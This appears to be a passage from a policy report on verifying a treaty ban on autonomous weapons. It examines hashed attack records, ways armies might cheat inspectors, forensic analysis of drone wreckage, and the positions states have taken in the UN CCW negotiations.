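If 1 per cent of attack records lack a valid command, checking 100 records at random gives a 63 per cent chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of finding at least one that lacks it. Checking 300 raises the chance to 95 per cent.

| Attacks without a valid command | Chance of finding one in 100 checks | Chance in 300 checks | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 99% | over 99.9% | 59 |
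| 1% | 63% | 95% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 10% | 26% | about 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 1% | 3% | about 30,000 |

These figures apply only to registered weapons and recorded attacks. An army could pass every check while a separate unit flew unregistered autonomous drones.

*Army of Drones Bonus program delivers results*, published by Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, reports 819,737 video-confirmed drone strikes in 2025. If an inspector needed half an hour for each record, checking a random sample of 300 would take 150 hours, or about a month's work. That would be enough to catch an army that regularly let its drones choose their own targets. If 1 per cent of the strikes, more than 8,000, had lacked a valid command, the sample would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them. If only 82 had lacked one, the same chance would require about 15,000 hours of checking, or nine working years. The chance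 that a sample of 300 would include any particular strike is less than one in 2,700.

Random checks are therefore suited to detecting repeated violations. To investigate a single massacre, the organisation would need the power to demand the record of that attack, and Altmann's scheme also gives it that power.

### Is it practical to record so many attacks?

Altmann argues that armies already routinely record remote-controlled attacks, so they would only have to add the hashing software, the glass boxes and a way to read them. He is probably right about storage. A 30-second record with two videos of 3 megabits a second each would take up about 22 megabytes. At that size, records of all of Ukraine's confirmed strikes in 2025 would take up about 18 terabytes, which fits on one large hard drive.

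Ukraine already collects strike videos on this scale, because its drone units earn points for confirmed hits and exchange the points for equipment. Each claim needs at least two supporting videos, such as one from the attacking drone and one from a surveillance drone overhead, according to the Philadelphia Inquirer's *Ukraine turns war into a video game* (2026), a Washington Post report. *More than 181,000 drones, UGVs, EW systems and other equipment delivered* (2026) reports that about 95 per cent of drone units have joined the scheme.

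The Ukrainian system rewards success, however, so a unit has no reason to submit a miss, or a hit that it would rather hide. A treaty would need records of every attack. According to Military Times' *Ukraine says more than 80% of enemy targets now destroyed by drones* (2026), President Zelensky said at an award ceremony, "We clearly record every single hit." The videos also show what the drone did but not who chose the target, because the picture looks much the same whether a pilot or a program is steering. The Washington Post could not independently verify the videos that one brigade gave it. A hash of each video, lodged with an outside body on the day of the strike, would at least have shown that nobody had edited the video since.

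Altmann also expects the added cost to be negligible compared with the cost of the weapons. This is plausible for a large drone that costs millions. But if a glass box with a clock, a sensor and a tamper-resistant chip cost $20, it would add about 6 per cent to the price of a $350 drone, and Ukraine would spend $60 million a year fitting the 3 million small drones it plans to build. That is affordable, but the expense would matter to an army short of drones.

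### How an army could cheat

A hash protects a record only from changes made after the console computes the hash, so it will still match a record that was false from the start.

The easiest fraud would be to have a soldier at the console press the button whenever the software prompted him. The record would be genuine and a person would have given the order, so the army might not even have broken the rule, although nobody had judged the target. A more determined army could let software send the orders and attach video of a soldier who wasn't there. The video would have to be ready when the order went out, but the army could film it in advance or generate it by computer. Gubrud and Altmann admit that it is "difficult" to prove that a particular person gave a command.

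Inspectors could make staging harder by comparing records. They might find the same hand movements in two attacks, one operator's code in use at two consoles at once, or someone who had apparently approved 300 attacks in an hour. For this they would need neighbouring records from the same shift, which a purely random sample rarely includes. They could also interview the operators.

An army could also deceive the sensors that feed the recorder. European lorries carry sealed digital tachographs, which record driving and rest times for inspectors to read later. Some drivers have fixed a magnet to the sensor on the gearbox so that the tachograph records a rest while the lorry is moving. An army could trick a weapon's glass box in a similar way if the box relied on the weapon's own software to report a launch. Gubrud and Altmann allow the box to detect firing independently, and a treaty should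 probably require this.

A clock can be wrong by accident or because someone set it wrong on purpose. A cheap quartz clock can gain or lose about 1.7 seconds a day, so two of them may disagree by 3.5 seconds after a day without correction. In the ordered attack above, the launch came only 0.7 seconds after the order, so clocks that far apart could make the launch seem to have come first. Satellite navigation normally supplies accurate time, but armies jam it. An army might also deliberately set a weapon's clock five seconds fast, which would change the recorded time of the unordered launch from 14:03:19.8 to 14:03:24.8 and make it look as if the order had come first.

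The two boxes could compare clocks over the link before each attack. Sending the identifier with the order would help more, because the weapon's glass box would then time the identifier's arrival and the launch by the same clock, which would not need to be right.

Armies will lose some records by accident, because shells destroy consoles and disks fail. The organisation would still hold the identifier, so it would know that a record had existed. If armies lost 2 per cent of their records this way, about six would be missing in a check of 300. An army that had illegally let software order another 1 per cent of its attacks could claim to have lost those records too. A treaty could require a second copy at another site within a day, and could treat losses above a set rate as a violation.

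Unregistered weapons are harder to deal with, because they have no glass boxes and their attacks leave nothing to match or sample. Gubrud and Altmann would require states to register every remotely operated weapon, but inspectors have no list of the weapons a state leaves out. This is a particular problem with small drones, which soldiers can assemble in a workshop near the front.

### Weapons that destroy themselves

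The 2013 scheme works best for a drone that fires a missile and flies home, because inspectors can read its glass box afterwards. Most of the drones in Ukraine explode on their targets, so they don't return for inspection.

In 2024, Altmann proposed that a self-destroying weapon send its data to the control station immediately before the attack. The station would store the data and compute both its own hash and the weapon's. This would preserve the information but make it much less independent, because the army's equipment would produce both halves of the evidence. The weapon's glass box could reduce the problem by signing the data with its own private key before sending it, so that the control station could pass the data on but not invent it. Altmann says that rules for self-destroying weapons still need to be devised.

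Signing would not help if the drone attacked after its link had failed. The register would show that the drone took off and never came back, just as it would if jamming had brought it down. Jajcay's team lost 31 per cent of its sorties to enemy jamming. If a similar unit let five drones in every hundred find and attack targets by themselves, its reported losses would rise to 36 per cent, and an inspector could not tell whether the increase came from those attacks or from a month of worse jamming.

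Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) describes a claim by Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, about an attack near Chasiv Yar around the middle of 2024. He said that ten drones cut their communication link, searched for targets and killed Russian soldiers with no person involved in the decision to attack. The claim became public only in June 2026, and Kyiv has not confirmed it. The article argues that such attacks may leave few operator logs or videos, which makes violations harder to verify and easier to deny.

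If the scheme had been in force and the ten drones registered, inspectors would have seen ten drones leave and no orders to attack. They might have asked about this, but the army could have answered that all ten were lost to jamming. The best evidence would have been on the Russian side, among the survivors and the wreckage.

### Has anyone tried it?

There seems to be no public record of anyone testing the complete scheme, in simulation or on a weapon. Gubrud and Altmann called their paper a "conceptual sketch". Eleven years later, Altmann was still asking computer scientists and engineers to develop and test the glass boxes, and said possible ways to cheat needed systematic study. He suggested starting with simulations and then testing hardware with governments' help, as Britain and Norway did when they practised checking the dismantling of nuclear warheads.

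The closest thing to a prototype is the sample code in *Building a Cryptographic Flight Recorder for Military AI*, a self-published 2026 specification that covers programs that recommend targets to commanders. Each log entry includes the hash of the previous entry, so deleting one breaks the chain. Every recommendation must have one human response, and the log records how long the commander spent reviewing the recommendation. These features would be useful additions to Gubrud and Altmann's scheme. But the code runs on an ordinary computer, with no weapon or launch sensor, and it uses a simplified stand-in for the digital signatures a real system would need.

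Altmann says the method poses no great technical hurdle, but the Lieber Institute's *Compliance by Design II* lists "the difficulty of generating auditable decision logs" among the complications for lawyers who review autonomous combat systems. They are partly discussing different problems, since it is much easier to record that a person pressed a button than to record why a neural network selected one target over another. The second problem would still arise for the automatic missile defences that a ban might exempt, because Gubrud and Altmann want those systems' attacks recorded too.

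### What wreckage can show

Kallenborn proposes studying recovered weapons. Armies that use millions of drones also lose enormous numbers of them, and a downed drone may still contain flight logs, altitude data, images and video. Investigators at Conflict Armament Research, an organisation that traces weapons, already identify drone components and work out where they came from.

Kallenborn draws two inferences from what a drone lacks. A drone with no way to receive commands probably operated by itself, while one without a chip designed for AI probably could not have. The first inference seems stronger because, as Mittelsteadt noted, ordinary processors can also run AI, particularly on small drones. A missing AI chip therefore rules out autonomous operation only if nothing else on board could have run the AI. Finding an AI chip proves little either way, because many remotely operated drones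 use one for terminal guidance.

Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia's new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) describes what Ukrainian military intelligence found in early examples of the V2U drone. They contained an Nvidia computer suited to AI, but also a router with a Ukrainian SIM card that could let a pilot fly the drone over the mobile-phone network. The hardware therefore did not show whether a person or the software had chosen the targets.

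Later wrecks provided more evidence. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* reports that V2Us Ukraine intercepted in June and July 2025 had mobile-network modems, but those intercepted in October and November had no modem or other external communication system. The drones reportedly also ran a neural network trained to recognise objects such as vehicles. CSIS concludes that Russia has probably used a fully autonomous weapon in combat.

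That conclusion is reasonable for the later drones. A weapon with a camera, software that recognises vehicles and no receiver cannot have waited in flight for a person to approve a target. Somebody could still have chosen a particular building or parked aircraft before launch, so an investigator would also want to see the instructions in the drone's memory. Russia's enemy held the wrecks, so a treaty organisation would need to be sure that nobody had removed the modems after the drones came down. That would be easier if its own staff recovered some of the drones.

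The evidence is weaker for the best-known V2U attack. In May 2025, seven of the drones reportedly circled over Velykyi Burluk, in the Kharkiv region, before diving at vehicles near a parcel office and people at a market. CSIS treats this as autonomous target selection. But the V2Us recovered in the next two months still had modems, so an operator could have picked the targets. Long War Journal draws conclusions only on the assumption that the drones identified the targets themselves.

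Kallenborn warns that forensic work has limits. Investigators often know the components and software of commercial drones, but rarely those of military ones. Drones may encrypt their data or destroy themselves, and a successful attack usually destroys the evidence. Investigators are therefore mostly left with drones that failed, which may not be typical.

Wreckage could be much more useful as evidence if a treaty also required registration. An investigator who found an armed drone with no glass box or registration number would have evidence of a violation without having to work out what its software did. The army could reply that soldiers had improvised the drone, but that would also violate the treaty.

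### Speed and numbers

The way weapons behave can also suggest that nobody was controlling them. Kallenborn and Altmann both mention very fast reactions and attacks by more drones than people could plausibly control.

Reaction speed is the less reliable sign. If a drone controlled through a geostationary satellite reacted to something within a tenth of a second, no operator could have caused the reaction, because the signals alone take longer than that. But a local radio link is much faster, so the observer would have to know which link the drone was using.

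Fast flying is even weaker evidence of whether a person ordered the attack. *On Your Own* (2025) describes races between autonomous drones and three human pilots. The drones had better average lap times and top speeds, but one pilot achieved better individual results. Terminal guidance also reacts at machine speed after a person has chosen the target. The relevant interval is between the target's appearance and the decision to attack it, but people on the ground seldom know when a drone first detected its target.

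CSIS describes a case where specialists used video to judge whether a person or software was steering a drone. The Russian manufacturer ZALA had reported that its Lancet drones hit fast-moving Ukrainian naval drones, which suggested that software guided the final approach. Ukrainian specialists who studied the footage thought the flight path looked more like a human pilot's. They may well be right, but nobody outside Russia can check their answer against the drone's records. A treaty organisation would need to test its experts on flights where the answer was known before relying on such judgements.

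A large number of drones is stronger evidence of autonomy when they attack separate moving targets. Suppose 200 drones strike 200 trucks on different roads within a minute. If an operator needs 20 seconds to judge each target, the attack would need 67 operators working at once. A large army might have that many, but it should then be able to produce 67 sets of records. Altmann describes a similar sign, in which a swarm splits into more independent groups than the available operators could have directed.

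Kallenborn notes that drones following pre-programmed satellite-navigation routes can look like an autonomous swarm, so he suggests watching whether they react to events. Drones that turn to follow trucks leaving a car park are not just flying a fixed route, but an observer would still have to rule out a human operator before concluding that they were autonomous.

### What each method can prove

| Method | What it can show | Against whom it works | How soon |
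|---|---|---|---|
| Matching identifiers with launches | Whether a console sent an order first | Treaty members, for registered weapons | At the next download |
| Opening the records | What the operator saw and did, unless the army staged it | Members that hand over the records | Months, up to about a year |
| Examining wreckage | Whether the weapon could receive orders or find targets | Any state whose weapons somebody recovers | Weeks to months |
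| Watching speed and numbers | That human control was unlikely | Any state, if somebody recorded the attack | Hours to days |

Only the records can show that an army obeyed the rule. A working receiver in the wreckage shows that a person could have ordered the attack, but not that a person did. Altmann suggests that states could use secure records even before a treaty exists, with a trusted intermediary holding the hashes and confirming that recordings are authentic. A government falsely accused of letting a drone choose its own victims could then offer the recordings as evidence.

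Examining wreckage and studying the weapon's behaviour are the only methods that would work against a state outside the treaty or a member that refuses to cooperate. They can also be fairly quick. Ukrainian intelligence published its findings on the V2U on 9 June 2025, about four months after the weapon's first known combat use, which Long War Journal dates to February.

Even four months may be too slow, because a state that expected to win a war in a week might accept being found out the following year. Gubrud and Altmann think their measures would be enough for autonomous weapons aimed at people and at targets without strategic importance. For weapons that could threaten a country's main forces, they say states may need stronger measures and would also have to rely on their own intelligence services to notice the preparations.

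## What have states proposed, and which weapons would be exempt?

States have not agreed to ban autonomous weapons, and the main drafts they have discussed would not require a communication link. On 21 November 2026, a CCW review conference in Geneva ended without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that members gave an expert group two years to develop an "instrument" and recommend whether it should be legally binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement and said a binding instrument was still possible, while the ICRC regretted a missed opportunity.

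The CCW works by consensus, so any of its 128 members can block a decision. According to the Mexican newspaper Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"*, the United States had proposed spending five years on a non-binding instrument, while campaigners and the ICRC wanted negotiations finished in one year. The two-year mandate falls between those timelines but does not settle whether the instrument would be legally binding.

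Few states oppose a treaty, but those that do are heavily armed. On 29 October, 163 states in the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, voted for a resolution calling for negotiations. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against it, and nine states abstained, including China, Iran and Saudi Arabia. North Korea boasted of a new AI-enabled torpedo system shortly afterwards, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026). The full Assembly normally votes on the committee's resolutions in December, but adopting this one would not oblige any state to negotiate.

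### What the experts' text would require

The expert group (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) finished three years of talks on 4 September 2026 by adopting a report with "elements" of a possible instrument. An earlier draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, set out the main controls in detail. The UN's disarmament office lists three more drafts between that one and the final report (UNODA, 2026), so the December provisions in the table are not the adopted wording.

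| Subject | December 2025 draft | Could a weapon without a link comply? |
|---|---|---|
| Human control | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | Yes, if people exercised it before launch |
| Intervention | The weapon may not significantly change its own mission parameters without a person | Yes, if the parameters stay fixed in flight |
| Deactivation and self-destruction | Timely deactivation "and/or" a mechanism that destroys, deactivates or neutralises the weapon | Yes, with a timer |
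| Time and area | Limits on duration, geographical scope and number of engagements, and a defined perimeter | Yes, with settings made before launch |

Because of the "and/or" in the deactivation provision, a weapon would not need a link. A drone with a radio that lets someone switch it off would comply, but so would a drone with no radio and a timer that destroys it after 30 minutes. Changing "and/or" to "and" would probably make a link compulsory for most weapons that fly beyond their operators' reach, but the link would only have to let a person stop the weapon. The draft also limited how many engagements a weapon could undertake "autonomously", which implies that it may attack without an order.

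In the last week of talks, states came closer to requiring a link when they discussed wording under which people would keep the capacity to "give effect to that judgment throughout the operation of the system". In the automatic transcript *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (United Nations, 2026), Singapore's delegate objected that the wording seemed to require constant human control, which contradicted the idea of autonomy. He also said such control was impossible in air defence, where threats may arrive within seconds.

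Taken literally, the wording would have required at least a working link for stopping the weapon throughout its flight. In one respect, that is stricter than a rule requiring authorisation, which lets a missile continue out of contact once someone has ordered the attack. The ICRC interpreted Ireland's proposed changes to the same paragraph more loosely. The ICRC's delegate said that the laws of war do not necessarily require direct control over the weapon itself, but that people must control its effects in a particular attack.

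Delegates also disagreed about whether the safeguards were obligatory. The ICRC called them a minimum that states could not treat as optional. Canada said they should depend on the context, that they were not existing obligations, and that states did not have to apply all of them together.

Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) reports that Russia, the United States and others then weakened the text. The final version dropped references to design, development, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Losing "design" matters most for a mandatory communication link, because the link is a design requirement. The December draft had at least asked states to take its prohibitions and measures into account when designing weapons.

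The group's description of autonomous weapons helps the case for a link. A few hours before the group adopted its report, its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, said that the words "is capable of" governed the whole description, according to an automatic United Nations transcript. The group had considered proposals to base the description on a weapon's purpose or primary function, but had not adopted them.

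Under that test, the rules might cover a drone like the Altius even if its operators approve every strike, although the rules would not necessarily forbid it. To keep a drone outside the rules, its owner would have to remove the capability, for example by installing a firing interlock that blocks every attack until a person orders it. The chair did not discuss interlocks, but a capability test gives states a reason to install them, unlike the American test, which depends on what a weapon is "intended" to do.

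The chair also clarified that a "specific group of targets" means a group that the people planning or carrying out the attack have identified themselves, such as a particular formation. If they specify only a class, such as tanks, and the weapon decides which tanks to hit, the weapon is autonomous. The clarification doesn't settle the case of the formation that scatters before the drones arrive, since the commander did identify those tanks.

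### What each position implies for a link

Russia's position is the hardest to reconcile with a common rule. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a September preparatory meeting, Russia's delegate called human control an important element but said each state should choose the forms and methods. He saw no convincing reason for new restrictions. A mandatory link would conflict with this position by imposing one form of control on every state. The United States proposed a non-binding instrument, which could in principle recommend fitting links but would give inspectors no right to check them.

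Israel's delegate told the experts that people can exercise judgement through design, operating limits, mission planning and the decision to activate a weapon, without continuous supervision. He welcomed a change from "human judgment and control" to "control and human judgment" because the old word order might suggest ongoing control. Türkiye also put on record that the text should not be read as requiring constant direct control, and added that it should not require anyone to share source code or training data. Inspecting an interlock would require access to some source code, so Türkiye's objections would apply to both the link and verification.

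China's position might allow for a mandatory link, but probably only one for stopping the weapon. Its working papers of 2018 and 2022 describe unacceptable weapons by five features: they are lethal, they act without human involvement throughout the task, nobody can stop them once they have started, their effects are indiscriminate, and they can learn to exceed what people expect of them. A weapon seems to need all five features to count as unacceptable. A link that let someone stop the weapon would remove the third, so a drone that had one could be acceptable even if it chose its own targets.

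The 2022 paper also describes acceptable autonomous weapons as ones that people can suspend at any time. Applied strictly, this standard would require a weapon to stand down whenever its link failed, because nobody could then suspend it. But China has not proposed such a rule in its recent public statements. In September it asked for a "mutually acceptable" mandate, and in October it abstained. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde, a researcher at the French Institute of International Relations, told Excélsior that China is deliberately ambiguous and supports a binding instrument only once conditions have "matured".

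The ICRC would restrict autonomous weapons much more than these governments would, but most of its proposed limits do not require a communication link. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC asked states to ban autonomous weapons that target people, to allow the rest to target only objects that are military by nature, and to limit how long and over what area they operate. It also calls for supervision, which would normally need a link, but it accepts self-destruction or self-neutralisation where the user cannot monitor the weapon.

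The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots wants to prohibit weapons that target people or that people cannot meaningfully control, and to restrict other autonomous weapons (Anews, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026). It also treats users' understanding of the system as part of control, so in a March statement it welcomed provisions on interfaces and training (Stop Killer Robots, 2026). A communication link could help to meet these demands, but the campaign would not be satisfied if operators approved targets without understanding how the software had found them.

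Some governments that favour binding rules have similar doubts. Bangladesh warned that a reference to "direct or indirect" control should not let human involvement become "merely remote or procedural". For example, an operator on another continent who approves whatever the software suggests would be involved only remotely and procedurally.

A majority of states could support negotiations and agree on target limits and testing, but still reject a mandatory communication link. By early September, 76 states wanted negotiations, including 70 of the CCW's 128 members, according to Human Rights Watch. Article 36's *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree* objected to Britain's absence from an earlier statement in which those 42 states called the draft ready for negotiation. Britain later told the experts that human mechanisms are only one part of the wider set of controls that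 may be needed.

### Defences against missiles

The case for an exemption is strongest for guns and interceptors that protect people from incoming missiles. Gubrud and Altmann would allow such a system to fire without a human order only if it defends a vehicle or place with people in it against projectiles that arrive too fast for a human decision. An accountable person must also supervise it, with adequate information and as much time as feasible to stop a mistaken attack. The system must never attack people autonomously, and it must wait for a human decision whenever there is time for one.

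The last condition could make a large difference in practice. Suppose a ship's radar stands 20 metres above the sea and a missile approaches at a height of 5 metres. The curve of the Earth hides the missile until it is about 28 kilometres away. At 300 metres a second, it would take about 92 seconds to reach the ship. If the ship's gun must open fire when the missile is 2 kilometres away, the crew has up to 85 seconds to approve the shot, minus the time it takes to detect and identify the missile. The gun would fire without approval only if nobody had answered by then.

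A missile flying at 900 metres a second leaves at most 28 seconds for the same steps, and less if the radar detects it late. Singapore's example of a threat that arrives within seconds is realistic for mortar shells and for missiles fired from nearby, but it does not justify leaving every air-defence system in automatic mode. The exemption also depends on identifying missiles correctly, which the Patriot batteries in Iraq and Kuwait failed to do in 2003.

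Cheap attack drones are a harder case because they are slow but arrive in large numbers. A Shahed flies at about 50 metres a second, so one detected 10 kilometres away takes 200 seconds to arrive, which is long enough for a person to approve an interceptor. But if 300 arrived together, a small crew might not be able to consider them all. Gubrud and Altmann's conditions concern how fast people can react, not whether an army may use automatic fire because it has too few operators. A treaty would need to settle that question, or an army could qualify for the exemption by understaffing its air defences.

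Their conditions would also exclude a gun that protects only an uncrewed ship. The argument is that losing a machine does not justify letting software decide to fire. Navies planning fleets of uncrewed ships would object, because an enemy could jam the link and then attack the defenseless ship. A compromise might let the gun fire automatically at missiles but not at boats or aircraft. The rule would have to specify permitted targets rather than gun models, because some close-in guns, such as newer versions of the American Phalanx, can also attack small boats and helicopters.

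### Homing missiles and the Harpy

A soldier who fires a heat-seeking missile normally chooses the target aircraft and waits for the missile's sensor to lock on before launching. The missile then needs no communication link, and neither Gubrud and Altmann nor the ICRC would treat it as an autonomous weapon.

Anti-ship missiles are a harder case, since many switch on their radar only near the end of the flight. A missile flying at 240 metres a second takes about seven minutes to travel 100 kilometres. A ship travelling at 30 knots can move 6.4 kilometres in that time, so the missile may have to search about 130 square kilometres of sea, where it could find a different ship. In May 1982, during the Falklands War, Argentine pilots fired two Exocet missiles at a British naval group. Decoys had probably drawn the missiles away from a warship before they hit the Atlantic Conveyor, a converted container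 ship, and killed twelve men.

The attack on the Atlantic Conveyor was probably lawful, because the ship was carrying military supplies, but it shows how little the person who launches such a missile may know about what it will hit. A treaty could require a link that lets the operator check the target when the missile's radar finds it. It could also exempt these missiles if the user had confirmed that the chosen ship was the only one in the search area. Inspectors could not verify that condition by examining the missile, because it would depend on how the navy used the weapon.

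The Israeli Harpy shows most clearly how the proposals differ. It circles for hours, searches for enemy radar signals and dives at the source, without an operator choosing the particular radar. A rule requiring an authorising link would ban it unless its owner added a link and an interlock. The ICRC's proposals could allow it if the user limited where and how long it searched, because a military radar is a military objective by nature. It would probably fall outside China's description because it does not learn.

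A radar's signal arguably identifies it as military more reliably than a video identifies a truck, so an operator might add little to the Harpy's identification of its target. But the signal doesn't show what is next to the radar, and a crew can park a mobile radar beside a hospital. Israel Aerospace Industries, which makes the Harpy, also makes the Harop, a related weapon with a camera and a two-way link that lets an operator choose the target or call off the attack. This suggests that a link is technically feasible for such weapons. Requiring one would still take away one of their advantages, the ability to work where jamming blocks communication.

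### When is a drone a mine?

Mines show why a treaty needs to define its exemptions by function. Gubrud and Altmann would exclude mines. This is practical because other treaties already cover them, and because requiring a person to order each explosion would abolish nearly every mine that a target sets off.

Some mines are no longer simple, however. Russia's PTKM-1R anti-tank mine detects vehicles by sound and ground vibration. When a vehicle comes close enough, the mine launches a small munition into the air, which searches for the vehicle from above and fires down at it. A drone could do something similar by landing beside a road, switching off its motors and taking off when a truck passed. If a treaty exempted any weapon that its owner called a mine, the drone's owner could exempt it by calling it a mine.

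Gubrud and Altmann suggest that a measure of complexity could distinguish automatic devices from autonomous weapons, but they do not give a threshold. It might be more practical to exempt only weapons that, once in place, cannot move to a target or search for one. A pressure mine would be exempt, but the waiting drone and the PTKM-1R would not. Naval mines that launch torpedoes would not be exempt either, so navies that own them would probably resist this test.

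### Drones converted by armed groups

The UN human rights office has warned that armed groups and criminal organisations could find it increasingly easy to get autonomous weapons that target people unless states prohibit them, Anews reports. The ICRC says such groups may also modify or misuse weapons made for others. A mandatory link would address part of this risk by making captured drones harder to convert.

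The rule would do much less about a drone that the group built itself. A hobby drone, a small computer and a grenade are all available without an arms dealer, and the drone isn't a weapon when the shop sells it. Requiring interlocks on every civilian drone wouldn't help either, because a hobby drone has no firing circuit to interrupt until the group adds the weapon, and the group would leave out the interlock.

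A treaty could still legally bind armed groups. The CCW's amended protocol on mines applies to every party in a civil war on a member's territory, including rebels, and a protocol on autonomous weapons could do the same. More than 50 armed groups have also signed a pledge against anti-personnel mines through Geneva Call, a Swiss humanitarian organisation. Groups that want recognition have some reason to sign such a pledge, but groups that deliberately attack civilians have very little.

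Controls on transfers would probably do more. States could make it a crime to supply a group with autonomous targeting software or weapons whose interlocks had been removed. Armenia asked for the experts' text to address the transfer and diversion of autonomous systems, but the chair's draft of 3 September did not address either. Software is easy to copy, so these controls would slow groups that depend on a foreign supplier more than those with a competent programmer.

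Armies might cite such groups as a reason to keep their own autonomous weapons. That argument is strongest for defences, which Gubrud and Altmann would partly exempt. It doesn't show that an army needs drones that hunt people without an operator, because the threat the army has to stop is the group's drones.

### Weapons already in service

Gubrud and Altmann would require states to declare their existing autonomous weapons and programmes when the treaty took effect, then destroy the weapons and end the programmes. The GGE on LAWS draft of December 2025 was less strict. It would have barred states from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that nobody could use lawfully, but would have let them keep the minimum number needed for training and for developing countermeasures. States would have had to destroy those weapons when they no longer needed them.

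The chair removed what was apparently a later version of that provision on 3 September. According to a United Nations transcript, he said some states rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" risked weakening obligations they already had. He said the matter might return in future negotiations. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion. Even the December version would have left the Harpy in service if its owner could use it lawfully, so a link rule would affect many more weapons than that version would have.

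A drone that already waits for an operator's order might need only a hardware interlock and an inspection. In 50 of the 154 weapons SIPRI counted, a person approves or begins the attack, so these may be the easiest to refit. A weapon with no receiver would need a radio, a way to show the operator the target, and a console. Withdrawing an old missile with no spare room inside could be cheaper than refitting it.

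Small drones would need a different approach, because an army at war uses up its stock quickly. A treaty could set a date after which every new drone must comply and a second date by which armies must use up or destroy the old ones. Missiles can stay in storage for decades, so they would need a longer transition. The cluster-munition treaty gives its members eight years to destroy their stocks, and the Mine Ban Treaty gives four.

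Refitting also leaves an army short of weapons for a while. Suppose a state has 10,000 loitering munitions and each takes one technician a day to convert. Fifty technicians would need 200 working days. The state would have good reason to wait if its rival had not started. The two could instead convert a tenth of their weapons at a time, with inspectors checking both sides before the next tenth, so that neither would be far behind if the other stopped.

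Declarations would be awkward for weapons whose autonomous and remotely operated versions differ only in software. Under the chair's capability test, a state might have to declare drones that it has always described as remotely operated. It could promise to delete the autonomous mode, but inspectors could not confirm that it had, whereas they could at least inspect an interlock if the state fitted one.

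A CCW protocol takes effect six months after 20 states accept it, and it binds only the states that accept it. The five governments that voted against negotiations could stay out and keep their weapons. Their neighbours would then have to decide whether to refit or withdraw their own weapons of the same kinds.
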